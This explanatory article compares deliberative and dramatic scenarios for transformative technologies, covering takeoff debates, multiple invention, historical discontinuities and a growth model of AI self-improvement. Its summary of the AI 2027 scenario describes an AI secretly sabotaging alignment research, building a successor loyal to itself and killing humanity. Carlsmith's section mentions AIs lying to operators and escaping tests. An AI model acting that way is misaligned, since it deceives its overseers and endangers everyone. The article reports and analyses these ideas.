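# Deliberative and dramatic scenarios for how transformative technologies develop

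## What separates a deliberative scenario from a dramatic one?

A transformative technology changes the economy and society about as much as the industrial revolution did. How the next one will arrive is an open question. People have asked it about nuclear energy and nanotechnology, and now ask it mostly about artificial intelligence (AI).

In the deliberative scenario that some writers expect, a transformative technology develops in many steps, through many actors, with time to argue, test and correct between steps. In the dramatic scenario that others expect, there is a short burst in which a breakthrough, or the acts of one person, group, state or AI, settles the technology's course. Neither label is an established technical term. Writers have drawn this contrast since the 1960s under several names that don't mean quite the same thing.

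"Dramatic" here means that a great deal depends on a short period of time, not that the story is thrilling or ends in a narrow escape. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote in *Creating Friendly AI* (2001) that "the Singularity isn't a drama", referring to the arrival of superhuman intelligence. Yet he became the best-known defender of the view that AI could improve itself very quickly. His remark was about preparation, because he thought people who expect to win narrowly probably won't win at all.

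### Scenarios and forecasts

A scenario is a connected account of how the future could unfold, with causes and consequences, whether or not anyone attaches a probability to it. A forecast is a claim about the future, usually with a probability or a date, that events can prove right or wrong. One text often contains both. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge (1993) expected technology to create greater-than-human intelligence and said he would be surprised if this happened before 2005 or after 2030. That is a forecast, because it gives dates that can be checked. In the same essay, he imagines researchers who are "just tweaking some parameters" when they set off a runaway growth in intelligence. That passage is a scenario, which no date can refute, and it helps a reader think through what an unannounced breakthrough would be like.

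Defense planners choose scenarios that are plausible, consequential and hard to prepare for, and they start preparing without waiting for agreement on how probable each one is, as Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) point out in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*. Sarma and colleagues want governments to treat forecasts of artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most economically valuable work at or above human level) the same way. Knowing only that an event has a 20 percent chance of happening does little to help an official judge whether a given policy would raise or lower that chance.

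Confusion arises when people mistake a scenario for a forecast. *The Rise of the Futurists* (Montgomery and Nelson, 2020) describes policymakers who use fictional scenarios, from war games to science fiction, to make predictions about AI. The word "scenario" adds to the confusion because it covers so many products. *The current state of scenario development* (Bishop, Hines and Collins, 2007) counts 23 variations of technique in eight categories.

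### The names the contrast has gone by

In the AI debate, "superintelligence" means AI that outperforms the best human experts at virtually every task, and "takeoff" means the period in which AI goes from roughly human level to far beyond it.

The idea of a burst is older than either term. According to the timeline in Muehlhauser's *AI Risk & Opportunity* (2012), the computing pioneer Alan Turing expected in 1951 that thinking machines would soon outstrip people, and the mathematician I. J. Good wrote of an "explosion" in 1959. Good gave the idea its lasting form in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He argued that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that surpassed people at every such activity could design still better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow.

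In a 1993 essay, Vinge named the event the Singularity and expected it to come faster than any earlier technical revolution. He also described a slower path, "intelligence amplification", in which better networks and interfaces make people themselves more capable.

The terms "hard takeoff" and "soft takeoff" distinguish dramatic scenarios from deliberative ones by how long they last. Yudkowsky's 2001 glossary says a hard takeoff takes days or hours. Vinge (2005), in *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005*, said it might take perhaps less than 100 hours, without obvious precursors, and compared its onset to an avalanche or an earthquake. A soft takeoff would last years, and people might still dispute when it began and ended.

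In late 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and Yudkowsky argued on their blogs over "foom", the possibility that an AI could improve its own abilities very quickly. In the exchange, collected in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013), Hanson doubted that a small team could ever get far ahead of the rest of the world by improving its own tools. Yudkowsky had a related dispute with the AI researcher Paul Christiano in September 2021. According to *MIRI Conversations Technology Forecasting and Gradualism*, Christiano defended a soft takeoff, in which investment and capability ramp up continuously, against Yudkowsky's hard takeoff.

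The current version of this contrast dates from 2025. *AI 2027*, a scenario by a group of forecasters, has superintelligence arriving within about two years. *AI as Normal Technology*, by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, describes AI's impact as taking decades, as electricity's did. Kapoor debated Eli Lifland, a co-author of *AI 2027*, on May 6, 2025, and their views were closer than the two titles suggest. The blogger dkalish reports in *Existential and/or Normal Technology* that Lifland conceded Kapoor's picture was plausible, though less likely than his own, and that neither expected artificial general intelligence to arrive overnight.

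### Three questions inside each label

These names refer to different things. Good described a mechanism, while hard and soft takeoff differ in duration. The 2008 debate was largely about whether one project could outpace everyone else, and the 2025 pair differ on how long a capable technology needs to change the world around it. "Deliberative" and "dramatic" each combine answers to three separate questions: how fast change comes, how many actors steer it, and whether people debate its path beforehand.

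Writers do not agree on how to measure pace. A slow takeoff takes months or years in the AI safety textbook from CeSIA, a French research center, and years or decades in LessWrong's *AI Takeoff*, a community encyclopedia entry. Writers also do not always measure the same process. In *Brief Notes on Hard Takeoff, Value Alignment, and Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Sarma (2017) distinguishes takeoff speed, the rate at which the AI systems' intelligence changes, from the disruption people feel. Sarma concludes that a hard takeoff would disrupt the world less than a soft one, since more intelligent systems would act with more insight. This assumes that the designers got the systems' goals right from the start, which is a lot to assume when they would have only hours to find a mistake.

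A technology's effects can come long after the capability itself. Sarma and colleagues distinguish three stages: technical capability, deployment, and the transformation of society. They cite a 2023 survey of AI researchers whose median date for machines that outperform humans at every task was 2047. Their median date for the full automation of labor, which also requires firms to put the machines to use, was 2116. Forecasters have since moved toward much earlier dates, but the 69-year gap between those answers came from the difference between the questions. Someone who expects rapid progress in the laboratory may therefore not disagree with someone who expects slow change in the economy.

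Arguments often link the number of actors to the pace of development. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) used language models to extract chains of reasoning from interviews on the Lex Fridman podcast. In one chain, the AI scientist Yann LeCun argues that gradual, iterative development can keep catastrophic risks manageable. Two of his premises are that breakthroughs spread quickly through the industry, so nobody keeps a decisive lead, and that countermeasures have followed breakthroughs throughout history. His conclusion therefore depends on both slow development and fast copying. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy starts from the opposite premise about correction, that existential risks allow no second chance.

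But a slow takeoff does not guarantee that many actors share the result. In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, Kokotajlo (2019) argued from historical analogies that one actor could gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough to dominate everyone else, even when AI progresses gradually. Because speed and concentration can vary separately, *Advanced AI possible futures* (Centre for Future Generations, 2025) uses them as the two axes for its five scenarios.

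The deliberative scenario is named for people arguing out a technology's path beforehand, which the usual vocabulary of takeoff has no word for. Researchers on other technologies have worked on this. Selin's *Negotiating Plausibility* (2014) describes the NanoFutures project, which presented the public with plausible futures for nanotechnology to start a discussion of its still unknown social effects. Work of this kind takes time. Responsible innovation, an approach to technology governance with a following in Britain and the EU, relies on anticipation and on consulting the people a technology affects. According to ASU Future of Being Human's *Responsible Innovation and accelerated AI development* (2025), these methods require time to think and openness to share, and both are missing from the world of *AI 2027* because of its machine speed, secrecy and geopolitical rivalry.

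So great speed can rule out deliberation, but slowness does not bring it about. Vinge observed that most developers who contribute to intelligence amplification do not recognize it as such, and a process can run for decades without its contributors recognizing it. The combinations below show how much the three answers can differ.

| Example | How fast? | Who steers? | Argued out beforehand? |
|---|---|---|---|
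| Electrification | Slow: decades | Many: inventors, utilities, factories, cities, households | No overall plan, though many local decisions |
| Manhattan Project, the American program that built the atomic bomb | Fast: about three years | Few: one government and its scientists, with allies | Yes, by a small circle in secret |
| Slow drift into dependence on AI | Slow: years or decades | Many, none of them in charge of the whole | No |
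| Negotiated slowdown of AI | Slow, by agreement | Several governments and companies | Yes, among the parties and perhaps in public |
| Hard takeoff set off by a chance experiment | Fast: hours or days | One laboratory at the start, then perhaps nobody | No |

Only the negotiated slowdown is deliberative on all three counts, and only the chance experiment is dramatic on all three. The historical cases are mixed. Electrification left ample time to correct mistakes, but no assembly ever met to decide whether society should be electrified. The Manhattan Project was carefully planned from start to finish, but nearly everyone the bomb would affect had no part in it. Slow drift is as gradual as a deliberative scenario and involves as many people, but it lacks the deliberation, so sorting scenarios by speed alone would misclassify it.

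### How the parts of a dramatic takeoff come apart

The dramatic label also needs taking apart, because several distinct ideas hide in the word "takeoff". The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, treats takeoff as the transition from some lower level of frontier AI capability, A, to a much higher and riskier level, B, and distinguishes five versions:

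- In a fast takeoff, the step from A to B happens very rapidly.
- In a discontinuous takeoff, it happens much faster than an extrapolation from history would have predicted.
- A concentrated takeoff leaves one actor or group, possibly an AI system itself, with much more powerful AI capabilities than anyone else.
- In an intelligence explosion, AI-driven feedback loops lead to explosive growth in capability, at least for some period. Many systems can take part.
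- In recursive self-improvement, one particular system improves itself, then uses the improved abilities to do so again.

These features can occur separately. Carlsmith's example is a takeoff that is fast but continuous with earlier trends, with no actor far ahead of the others and no feedback loop behind it. For a mechanism that could produce a fast takeoff without feedback, Carlsmith draws on the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who called it a hardware overhang. If many powerful computers already exist when someone finds the software that makes advanced AI possible, capability can jump as soon as people run that software at scale, without any AI having improved another. Feedback can also occur without a fast takeoff. A system may improve itself several times but gain less each round until the improvement stops, which is why Carlsmith holds that anyone who predicts an explosion must justify the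 claim that the loop accelerates.

The distinctions matter because people tend to treat the versions as a package. Carlsmith had met readers who assumed that AI could endanger humanity's survival only through some combination of the five, and set out an argument for the danger that assumes none of them. Speed still matters in that argument, because a rapid rise in capability leaves little time to act on warnings, such as a weak system lying to its operators or trying to escape its test environment. But even with enough time, developers may respond badly. If they penalize a system for lying, Carlsmith notes, they may teach it to avoid only the lies they would detect.

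Even "slow" and "fast" mislead when they stand alone. The essay *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff* describes Christiano's proposal to define takeoff by economic growth. Under this definition, a takeoff is slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. An economy that grows by 3 percent a year takes about 23 years to double, so this "slow" takeoff would be the fastest growth in history. One contributor to the online discussion *Slow takeoff is a terrible term for maybe even faster* objected that softer words such as "smooth" and "gradual" also mislead, because they suggest that ordinary people would have time to follow events and exert control, when the change might look abrupt to them.

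Whether a change counts as a discontinuity depends on which trend you extrapolate. *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff* gives the industrial revolution as an example. Technology progressed much faster between 1800 and 1900 than between 1700 and 1800, so an observer in 1800 who extrapolated from the previous century would not have predicted the speedup.

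## How did earlier transformative technologies arrive?

People who expect a breakthrough to settle a technology's course can point to the atomic bomb, which went from a laboratory finding to a weapon in under seven years. Those who expect many steps by many people can point to the steam engine, which took about a century to go from pumping out mines to pulling trains. These examples raise the factual questions of whether particular people made the difference and how often a technology leaps far ahead of its past trend.

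### Heroes and multiples

According to the heroic theory of invention, great individuals cause great inventions, which would have arrived much later without them. Lemley (2011), in *The Myth of the Sole Inventor*, finds that American patent law is based on this theory and assumes that a lone genius can solve problems that experts cannot.

The rival idea is multiple discovery, in which several people independently make the same invention or finding at about the same time. If that is the normal pattern, inventions arrive when the knowledge, tools and demand are in place, and who gets the patent is partly luck. The sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas made the classic case for it in 1922 with a list of 148 examples. According to AcaWiki's summary of *Are Inventions Inevitable?*, they concluded that inventions do not depend on any single inventor and are inevitable once their preconditions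 exist.

Kelly (2010) describes how Ogburn and Thomas combed scientists' biographies, letters and notebooks for parallel discoveries between 1420 and 1901. Five men, including Robert Fulton, each claimed the steamboat as their exclusive discovery, and at least six claimed to have been the first to apply electricity to the railroad. Ogburn and Thomas suggested that the electric railroad was inevitable once railroads and electric motors existed.

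The sociologist Robert K. Merton took up the subject again in 1961 and found 261 cases, according to Brian Potter's *How Common Is Multiple Invention?* (2025). Merton called them "multiples" and discoveries made only once "singletons". Merton (1963) remarked in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* that the idea of multiple discovery was itself a multiple, since Macaulay, Engels and Einstein had all hit on it. His strongest claim, quoted in *Classics in Historiography of Science*, was that all scientific discoveries are "in principle multiples", so that only singletons need a special explanation. Many of the chemist Henry Cavendish's results, for example, remained unknown after his death, and other scientists made the same discoveries again.

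Lemley extends the argument to the most famous inventions. Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed for the telephone on the same day. Thomas Edison found a better filament for the light bulb, which others had already developed. The Wright brothers flew first, but Glenn Curtiss and others soon built better aircraft, which the Wrights delayed for over a decade with patent lawsuits. Lemley also cites evidence that 90 to 98 percent of modern patent suits target people who developed the technology independently. That figure is weaker support for simultaneous invention than it seems, because someone can invent a technology independently long after the first inventor did.

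### Would someone else have done it?

Ogburn and Thomas looked for parallel cases, so their list can't show how many inventions had only one inventor. Clancy's *How common is independent discovery?* collects studies that do measure parallel cases against a total, and their rates are low. In a 1966 survey of 1,947 academics, 1.2 percent said someone had already beaten them to the result they were working on, which implies a risk of about 2.5 percent over a whole project. Structural biologists deposit almost every finished protein model in one database, where 2.9 percent of proteins had more than one independent discoverer. Among American patents the rate was about 0.02 percent, based on 1,329 rulings on who invented first and some 6.3 million successful applications.

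Clancy then asks what would happen if a researcher dropped an idea. If there is a 2 to 3 percent chance each year that somebody else publishes it, the chance that nobody has done so after 20 years is still between 54 and 67 percent (0.97 and 0.98, each raised to the twentieth power). For an idea that many people can see is important, the yearly chance might be 10 percent, which lowers the chance that it stays unpublished for 20 years to 12 percent. So central ideas probably have many backup discoverers, while peripheral ones have few. Clancy thinks the ideas most likely to be lost are those whose importance becomes clear only afterward, since few people are looking for them.

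Potter, who writes about the history of technology, tried to measure how often more than one person or team attempted the same major invention. Potter examined about 190 inventions from 1800 to 1970, drawn from a Wikipedia list of inventions with a profound and lasting effect. For 105 of them, more than one person or team had made a plausible attempt, and the share changed little over time or between fields.

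The number depends heavily on what qualifies as the same invention. Potter's 105 matched inventions include the transistor, because the physicist Julius Lilienfeld patented a similar idea in 1926, 22 years before Bell Labs filed for its own patent. Lilienfeld almost certainly could not have built a working transistor with the materials of the time. If a match requires two versions that worked or nearly worked, the number drops to 72, or 38 percent. Potter found no second success for the other 118 inventions, though obscure failures and near misses often leave no record.

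When the First World War cut scientists off from their enemies' journals, citations to work from the other side fell by 85 percent, and the topics of the two camps' papers drifted further apart each year until the war ended. If discoveries were inevitable, the two camps should have kept finding the same things. Something similar happened to Soviet and American mathematics during the Cold War. The Harvard mathematician Persi Diaconis had been stuck on a problem for 20 years when he learned, around 1990, that Soviet researchers had done a great deal of work on such problems.

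Merton thought individuals still mattered even when discoveries were multiples, meaning that several people made them independently. He described a genius as someone whose discoveries others would eventually have made, though it would have taken many lesser scientists to make them all. He also pointed out that historians know who succeeded but seldom how many others tried and failed, so nobody can say how many competent people must work on a problem before a solution becomes likely. If funding agencies eliminate "wasteful duplication" and leave one team on a problem, they may prevent the discovery.

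Even an inevitable invention can arrive early or late. The first telegraph cable across the Atlantic failed in 1858 after about a month, and the public lost faith in the project. The American businessman Cyrus Field led all five attempts to lay a cable, invested a good deal of money, and kept founding companies until a cable worked in 1866. Without him, someone else would surely have connected the continents eventually, but perhaps years later.

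The number of years a single person could save has probably shrunk. In another essay, which (Roughly) Daily excerpts at length, Potter had an AI model estimate when each of 166 major inventions first became possible. By its estimates, three quarters of the inventions made since 1900 appeared no more than ten years after they would have been straightforward. Potter admits that these are an AI's guesses, and no one can re-run history to see whether the same inventions appear, which is the test that *Progression of the Inevitable* proposes for any claim of inevitability. If the guesses are roughly right, a modern inventor brings an invention forward by years rather than generations, though a few years can still matter enormously when the invention is a weapon.

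### Sudden jumps in the record

An invention with many contributors can still arrive abruptly, so its pace has to be examined separately. AI Impacts, a research group that studies how AI might develop, spent several years looking for technologies that advanced far ahead of their past trends. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) reports the results for 38 trends, such as the height of the tallest building and the speed of an Atlantic crossing.

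The researchers fitted a line or an exponential curve to a trend's past. When a new record beat the curve, they calculated how many more years the old trend would have needed to reach the same level. A jump of ten years or more counted as a discontinuity, and one of a hundred years or more as a large one. Grace called a discontinuity "robust" if it lay clearly outside any plausible reading of the earlier trend. Ten events produced discontinuities that were both large and robust.

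| Event | Year | Record it broke | Size or circumstances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser | 2650 BC | Tallest structure | 62.5 meters, against 13 before |
| SS *Great Eastern* | 1858 | Largest ship | About five times the weight of any earlier ship |
| First transatlantic telegraph | 1858 | Time to send a short message across the Atlantic | Hours, against more than a week by ship |
| Second transatlantic telegraph | 1866 | The same | The first cable that lasted |
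| Paris Gun | 1918 | Highest altitude reached by human means | 25 miles, against about 1 |
| First nonstop transatlantic flight | 1919 | Speed across the Atlantic | About four times the fastest liner |
| George Washington Bridge | 1931 | Longest bridge span | A much thinner deck, built on a new theory |
| Nuclear weapons | 1945 | Power of an explosive relative to TNT | About 4,500, against 2 |
| First intercontinental ballistic missile | 1957 | Speed of a military payload across the Atlantic | Moscow to New York in 24 minutes, against 14 hours |
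| The superconductor YBa2Cu3O7 | 1987 | Warmest superconductor | Over 90 kelvin, against about 30 |

About a third of the trends had at least one such jump, but that share is an upper limit for technology in general, because people suggested many of the trends because they suspected a jump. Grace puts the average rate at about one large jump per trend every thousand years. Though rare, those jumps accounted for an average of 14 percent of a trend's total progress.

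How far ahead of its time a technology appears also depends on the curve used to describe earlier progress. The *Great Eastern* was about 400 years ahead of a linear or exponential trend. But British warships had been growing along a steeper curve that would have reached infinity in the late 1860s, and the ship was only 11 to 13 years ahead of that curve.

How suddenly a technology breaks a record is a poor guide to how much it changes the world. Several jumps had little effect. The *Great Eastern* lost money for years, and the German army built the Paris Gun mainly to frighten Parisians. Egypt's builders soon surpassed Djoser's pyramid, but nobody built anything taller than their tallest pyramid for almost four thousand years. Yet the researchers found no robust jump from the printing press, the cotton gin or penicillin.

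Some of the jumps also followed long, gradual progress that the chosen measure did not show. Aircraft got faster every year after 1903, but none could cross the Atlantic until its range reached about 1,600 miles. When one did, 16 years of steady improvement appeared in the record all at once. The same was true of missiles, and Grace thinks that someone tracking the rise in rocket speeds could have predicted the jump of 1957.

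A jump often began a period of faster progress. The growth rate changed sharply at least once in 15 of the trends, and in 14 of those a sharp change coincided with a discontinuity. For example, the record temperature for superconductors had reached about 125 kelvin by 1988, a year after the big jump. The study's two AI trends, image recognition and chess, showed no substantial discontinuity, but both predate today's general-purpose models.

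### The atomic bomb, 1938 to 1945

The atomic bomb is the strongest example of the dramatic scenario because both the jump in explosive power and its consequences were enormous. Over about a thousand years, chemical explosives had gone from half the strength of TNT to twice its strength. If that growth had continued linearly, matching the bomb would have taken about three million years. If it had continued exponentially, doubling every 500 years, it would have taken about 5,600 years.

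In December 1938, the chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann in Berlin found barium in uranium that they had bombarded with neutrons. Within weeks, the physicists Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch explained that the uranium nucleus had split, and laboratories in several countries confirmed it. By the spring of 1939, teams in Paris and New York had each shown that a splitting nucleus releases more neutrons, which could split other nuclei in a chain reaction.

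Up to this point the story fits multiple discovery well. Irène Joliot-Curie's laboratory in Paris had come close to finding fission in 1938, and the physicist Leo Szilard had patented the idea of a chain reaction in 1934, before anyone knew which element could sustain one. Germany organized a uranium project in 1939. In 1940 Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, both refugees in Britain, calculated that a bomb would need only a small amount of the rare isotope uranium-235. Soviet and Japanese physicists were also studying chain reactions.

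Germany and the United States both knew that an atomic bomb might be possible, but only the United States built one. German officials decided in 1942 against an industrial effort, and their scientists never got a reactor to sustain a chain reaction. The United States put its army in charge the same year and spent about $23 billion in 2018 dollars, according to Grace. Nobody knew which way of making the explosive material would work, so the Manhattan Project built plants for several methods of enriching uranium and reactors for making plutonium at the same time. When tests in 1944 showed that plutonium would not work in the simple design planned for it, the laboratory at Los Alamos reorganized itself around a much harder design. The project had enough money and urgency to pursue several paths at once, so it could fail on one without losing a year.

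Grace lists features of the bomb that could explain the size of the jump. Fission was a new source of energy that releases far more per kilogram than any chemical reaction. Physicists seem not to have realized that a bomb was possible until it was already worth building at huge scale, so there was no long period of small attempts. A chain reaction also requires a critical mass, so developers could not start with a tiny bomb and improve it, and even steady work would produce a sudden advance.

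The jump was much less clear by other measures. Grace found that nuclear weapons were not obviously cheaper than TNT for causing an explosion. American bombers killed about as many people in one night of firebombing Tokyo in March 1945 as the atomic bomb killed in Hiroshima, but that raid took around 300 planes.

The Manhattan Project most clearly affected when the bomb arrived, and so who got it first. Multiple discovery explains why several countries could have built a bomb, though it doesn't explain why one did so by 1945. The Soviet Union tested one in August 1949 and Britain in 1952, but both had learned from the American effort, the Soviets partly through spies, and both knew from Hiroshima that a bomb would work. Without the Manhattan Project, a bomb would probably still have appeared, but years later and after the war. That delay could have mattered a great deal, because governments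 began negotiating over nuclear arms control only after the bomb had destroyed two cities.

### The steam engine

The steam engine has no single date of invention. Thomas Savery patented a steam-driven pump in 1698, and by 1712 a better engine by Thomas Newcomen was draining an English coal mine. Newcomen's engine heated and cooled the same cylinder at every stroke, which wasted most of its fuel. James Watt's improvement, patented in 1769, condensed the steam in a separate vessel so that the cylinder could stay hot.

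Lemley stresses that Watt therefore contributed a particular kind of steam engine, not the idea of one. Others were experimenting along similar lines. Watt's engine was still an important contribution, because it saved so much coal that he and the manufacturer Matthew Boulton could charge customers a third of the savings. Their patent kept competitors from using the design until 1800. Lemley argues that this pushed them toward other approaches, and that one of these, high-pressure steam, made the engine practical. Here too, a few people influenced the path and timing, though no single step settled the outcome.

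Adoption was slower still. In 1800, waterwheels supplied more power to British industry than steam did, and steam caught up only around 1830. Electrification later had a similar lag between invention and effect.

The long interval gave steam engineers time to learn from accidents. In 1803 a boiler built by Richard Trevithick, a British pioneer of high-pressure steam, exploded at Greenwich and killed several people. Watt's side used the disaster to argue against any use of high pressure. Trevithick fitted later boilers with a second safety valve and a lead plug that would melt before the boiler ran dry. The dispute went on for years while high-pressure and low-pressure engines were both in use. The makers of the atomic bomb had no such interval. They tested the plutonium design once, on July 16, 1945, and the army dropped a bomb of that design on Nagasaki 24 days later. The army dropped the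 uranium bomb on Hiroshima without a full test beforehand.

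## Could AI improve itself in a sudden burst?

Unlike an atomic bomb, an AI system can help researchers design its successor, because AI research consists largely of reading, reasoning and writing code. I. J. Good's idea of an intelligence explosion depends on this ability. Earlier technologies offer no close precedent for it.

Most of the recent versions of Good's argument are only about software, because a chip factory takes years to build, while a lab can run a better algorithm on the chips it already owns. If progress ever comes in a sudden burst, it will most likely start in software.

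### How the loop works

1. A lab trains an AI that can do some of the work of AI research, such as writing the code for experiments.
2. The lab runs many copies of it at once, which adds research effort faster than hiring could.
3. The extra effort turns up better algorithms, training methods and data.
4. The better software makes the next AI more capable, or lets the same chips run more copies of it.
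5. This stronger workforce goes back to step 3.

AI can improve itself only as fast as the slowest necessary step in the research allows. Suppose AI does nine tenths of a project instantly, and people take as long as before to do the remaining tenth. The project then goes ten times as fast, and a better AI won't speed it up further until it takes over some of the people's work. Partial automation can therefore make research much faster without causing an intelligence explosion.

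### Why some loops accelerate and others fade

The standard model of the loop comes from the economics of growth. Let S be the level of AI software, for example how much useful work a fixed set of chips can do with it, and let R be the research effort that goes into improving it. Then:

growth rate of S = c · R^λ · S^(−β)

The constant c sets the overall speed. The exponent λ (lambda) describes how much extra effort speeds up progress. At λ = 1, doubling the effort doubles the pace, and at lower values some of the extra effort is wasted, for instance because teams repeat each other's experiments. The exponent β (beta) describes how much harder new ideas are to find as software improves. At β = 1, a team of constant size progresses half as fast each time S doubles.

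While people do the research, R grows only as fast as labs can add staff and equipment. Once AI does all of it, R grows in proportion to S, because software that is twice as efficient lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. Replacing R with S in the formula gives a growth rate proportional to S^(λ−β). Progress then speeds up if the ratio λ/β, usually called r, is above 1 and slows down if it is below 1.

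If β = 1 and r = 1.2, each doubling of the software multiplies its growth rate by 2^0.2, or about 1.15, so the next doubling takes 0.87 times as long. The larger AI workforce more than makes up for the greater difficulty of finding ideas. If r is instead 0.7, the larger workforce doesn't fully make up for that difficulty, and each doubling takes 1.23 times as long as the last. After ten doublings, which make the software about a thousand times better, the growth rates in the two cases are far apart.

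| r (with β = 1) | Second doubling | Tenth doubling | All ten together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0.87 | 0.29 | 5.8 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 10 |
| 0.7 | 1.23 | 6.5 | 30.3 |

*Times are multiples of the time the first doubling takes.*

The strength of the acceleration also depends on β. With r = 1.2 and β = 0.5, each doubling takes 0.93 times as long as the one before, which is a much gentler acceleration.

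Taken literally, the model has S reaching infinity in a finite time whenever r is above 1. In the example with r = 1.2 and β = 1, that takes about 7.7 times as long as the first doubling. Real software can't do this, because every task needs some minimum amount of computation. The burst would end near that limit, or earlier if r fell below 1 as researchers used up the easier improvements.

A burst is possible even if r is below 1, because handing the research over to AI could itself suddenly speed up progress. If progress became eight times faster at that moment and r were 0.7, the software would improve a thousandfold before the pace fell back to its old level.

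### Estimates of r

In 2025 the researchers Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson estimated the returns to software research, r, and argued that progress could plausibly accelerate once that research was fully automated. Davidson and Houlden built on this work in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, for the research group Forethought. Their model depends on r, how much faster software progress becomes when AI takes over the research, and how far software can improve before reaching its limits.

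Davidson and Houlden put r between 0.4 and 3.6, with a middle value of about 1.2. They estimated a 60 percent chance that full automation would produce more than three years of AI progress, at recent rates, in less than one year, and about a 20 percent chance that it would produce more than ten years of progress in that time.

The range for r includes values above and below 1, so the loop may or may not accelerate. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* acknowledges that both studies draw heavily on estimates that Besiroglu and colleagues published in 2024, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if each had gathered its own data. Labs were adding both staff and chips during the years that such estimates cover, which makes it hard to tell what extra staff alone would have achieved.

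### The loop as a story: *AI 2027*

In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues (2025) give the most detailed account of the loop, a month-by-month story about a fictional American company, OpenBrain, and its Chinese rival, DeepCent. They intended the story as a prediction and picked 2027 because it was the most likely year in their forecasts, although their median dates were somewhat later.

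They measure the loop with a "progress multiplier", which compares the speed of algorithmic research with and without AI's help. At a multiplier of 1.5, a lab achieves in one week what would otherwise take a week and a half.

| Date in the story | OpenBrain's system | Progress multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Agent-1, good at well-specified coding | 1.5 |
| January 2027 | Agent-2, nearly as good as the top research engineers | 3 |
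| March 2027 | Agent-3, a superhuman coder | 4 |
| June 2027 | Agent-3, after further training | 10 |
| September 2027 | Agent-4, better at AI research than any human | 50 |

OpenBrain builds Agent-1 to be especially good at AI research, because it expects automated research to put it ahead of its competitors. In February 2027 Chinese agents steal the weights of Agent-2, the numbers that make up the trained model, and the theft intensifies the arms race between China and the United States. In March OpenBrain's AI researchers find two major improvements. The first lets a model reason in long lists of numbers, which people cannot read, instead of in words. In the second, a model uses a great deal of computing power to produce very good answers, and OpenBrain trains its successor to give equally good answers with less. By June most of OpenBrain's human staff can no longer contribute anything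 useful.

OpenBrain fails at alignment, the task of making an AI pursue the goals its developers intend. Its training rewards success at difficult tasks and can check honesty only in narrow areas. As a result, Agent-4 aims to continue AI research and gain influence, with no concern for human preferences. It secretly holds back on alignment research that could expose it. The safety team grows suspicious when adding random noise to copies of Agent-4 improves their performance on some alignment tasks, as though the noise had disrupted deliberate sabotage.

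In October 2027 a whistleblower leaks the team's memo to the press. A committee of company executives and government officials has to decide whether to keep using Agent-4, with DeepCent only two months behind. The story then splits into two endings, each beginning with a 6–4 vote.

In the *AI 2027* ending where the committee votes to continue, Agent-4 designs its successor, Agent-5, to serve Agent-4's interests. Superintelligence arrives in December 2027. Agent-5 wins the trust of politicians and generals mostly by giving them excellent advice, and the United States and China fill special economic zones with robot factories. In 2029 their AIs arrange a peace treaty that replaces both AIs with a joint successor, which secretly inherits their goals. The successor kills almost everyone with biological weapons in mid-2030, when people have become an obstacle to its factories.

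In the other ending of *AI 2027*, the committee votes to slow down. OpenBrain cuts Agent-4's copies off from their shared memory so they can no longer coordinate easily. When researchers question isolated copies about their past work, the copies contradict one another, and the company shuts Agent-4 down. OpenBrain goes back to a design that reasons in readable English. The first such model, Safer-1, has a multiplier of 20, compared with 70 for Agent-4. To protect America's lead, the government merges the country's top AI projects, which raises OpenBrain's share of the world's AI computing power from 20 to 50 percent. This gives OpenBrain enough time to build a trustworthy successor in January 2028 and superintelligence in April. Disease and poverty recede, people settle the solar system, and a small committee controls the AIs that made this possible.

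Slowing down postpones superintelligence by only four months. Both endings are therefore dramatic scenarios, in which humanity's survival depends on how one or two committee members vote. Public anger influences that vote in the second ending, but the public had learned of Agent-4's existence only weeks earlier.

AI 2027 describes AIs that go from doing most of a research engineer's job to outperforming all humans at everything over the course of 2027, but it gives a plausible range of up to five times faster or slower. At the slow end, the change would take about five years, long enough for several elections and many rounds of testing.

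### What could slow the loop down

*AI 2027* itself emphasizes one obstacle, a shortage of compute (the computing power that labs use to train and run AI systems). Researchers need compute for experiments, and thinking faster does not give them more of it. In March 2027, OpenBrain's 200,000 copies of Agent-3 equal 50,000 of the best human coders, each working at 30 times normal speed, yet algorithmic research goes only four times faster. Overall progress speeds up even less, because the story attributes about half of normal AI progress to growth in compute, which continues at its usual speed. In June, a tenfold speedup in algorithmic research therefore makes overall progress only about five times faster.

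Suppose research effort depends equally on researchers and on compute for experiments, so that doubling either one alone multiplies R by the square root of 2, or about 1.41. If the stock of chips stays fixed, the loop accelerates only when r is above 2. The middle estimate of r, 1.2, would produce an explosion without this compute constraint, but with it the burst fades.

Defenders of the explosion can answer that better software also reduces the compute each experiment needs. If a doubling in efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many experiments, the effective supply of compute grows along with S, and the threshold moves back to 1. An AI with better judgment could also learn more from each experiment. *AI 2027* relies on this second answer for its highest multipliers. Above about 25, it assumes an AI that chooses experiments much better than the best human researchers do.

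Cheaper experiments help less if a lab must test ideas at the full scale of its newest models to learn what it needs. Those models tend to grow, so each decisive test would cost as much as ever. Much of the disagreement about an intelligence explosion is over how far small experiments can replace large ones.

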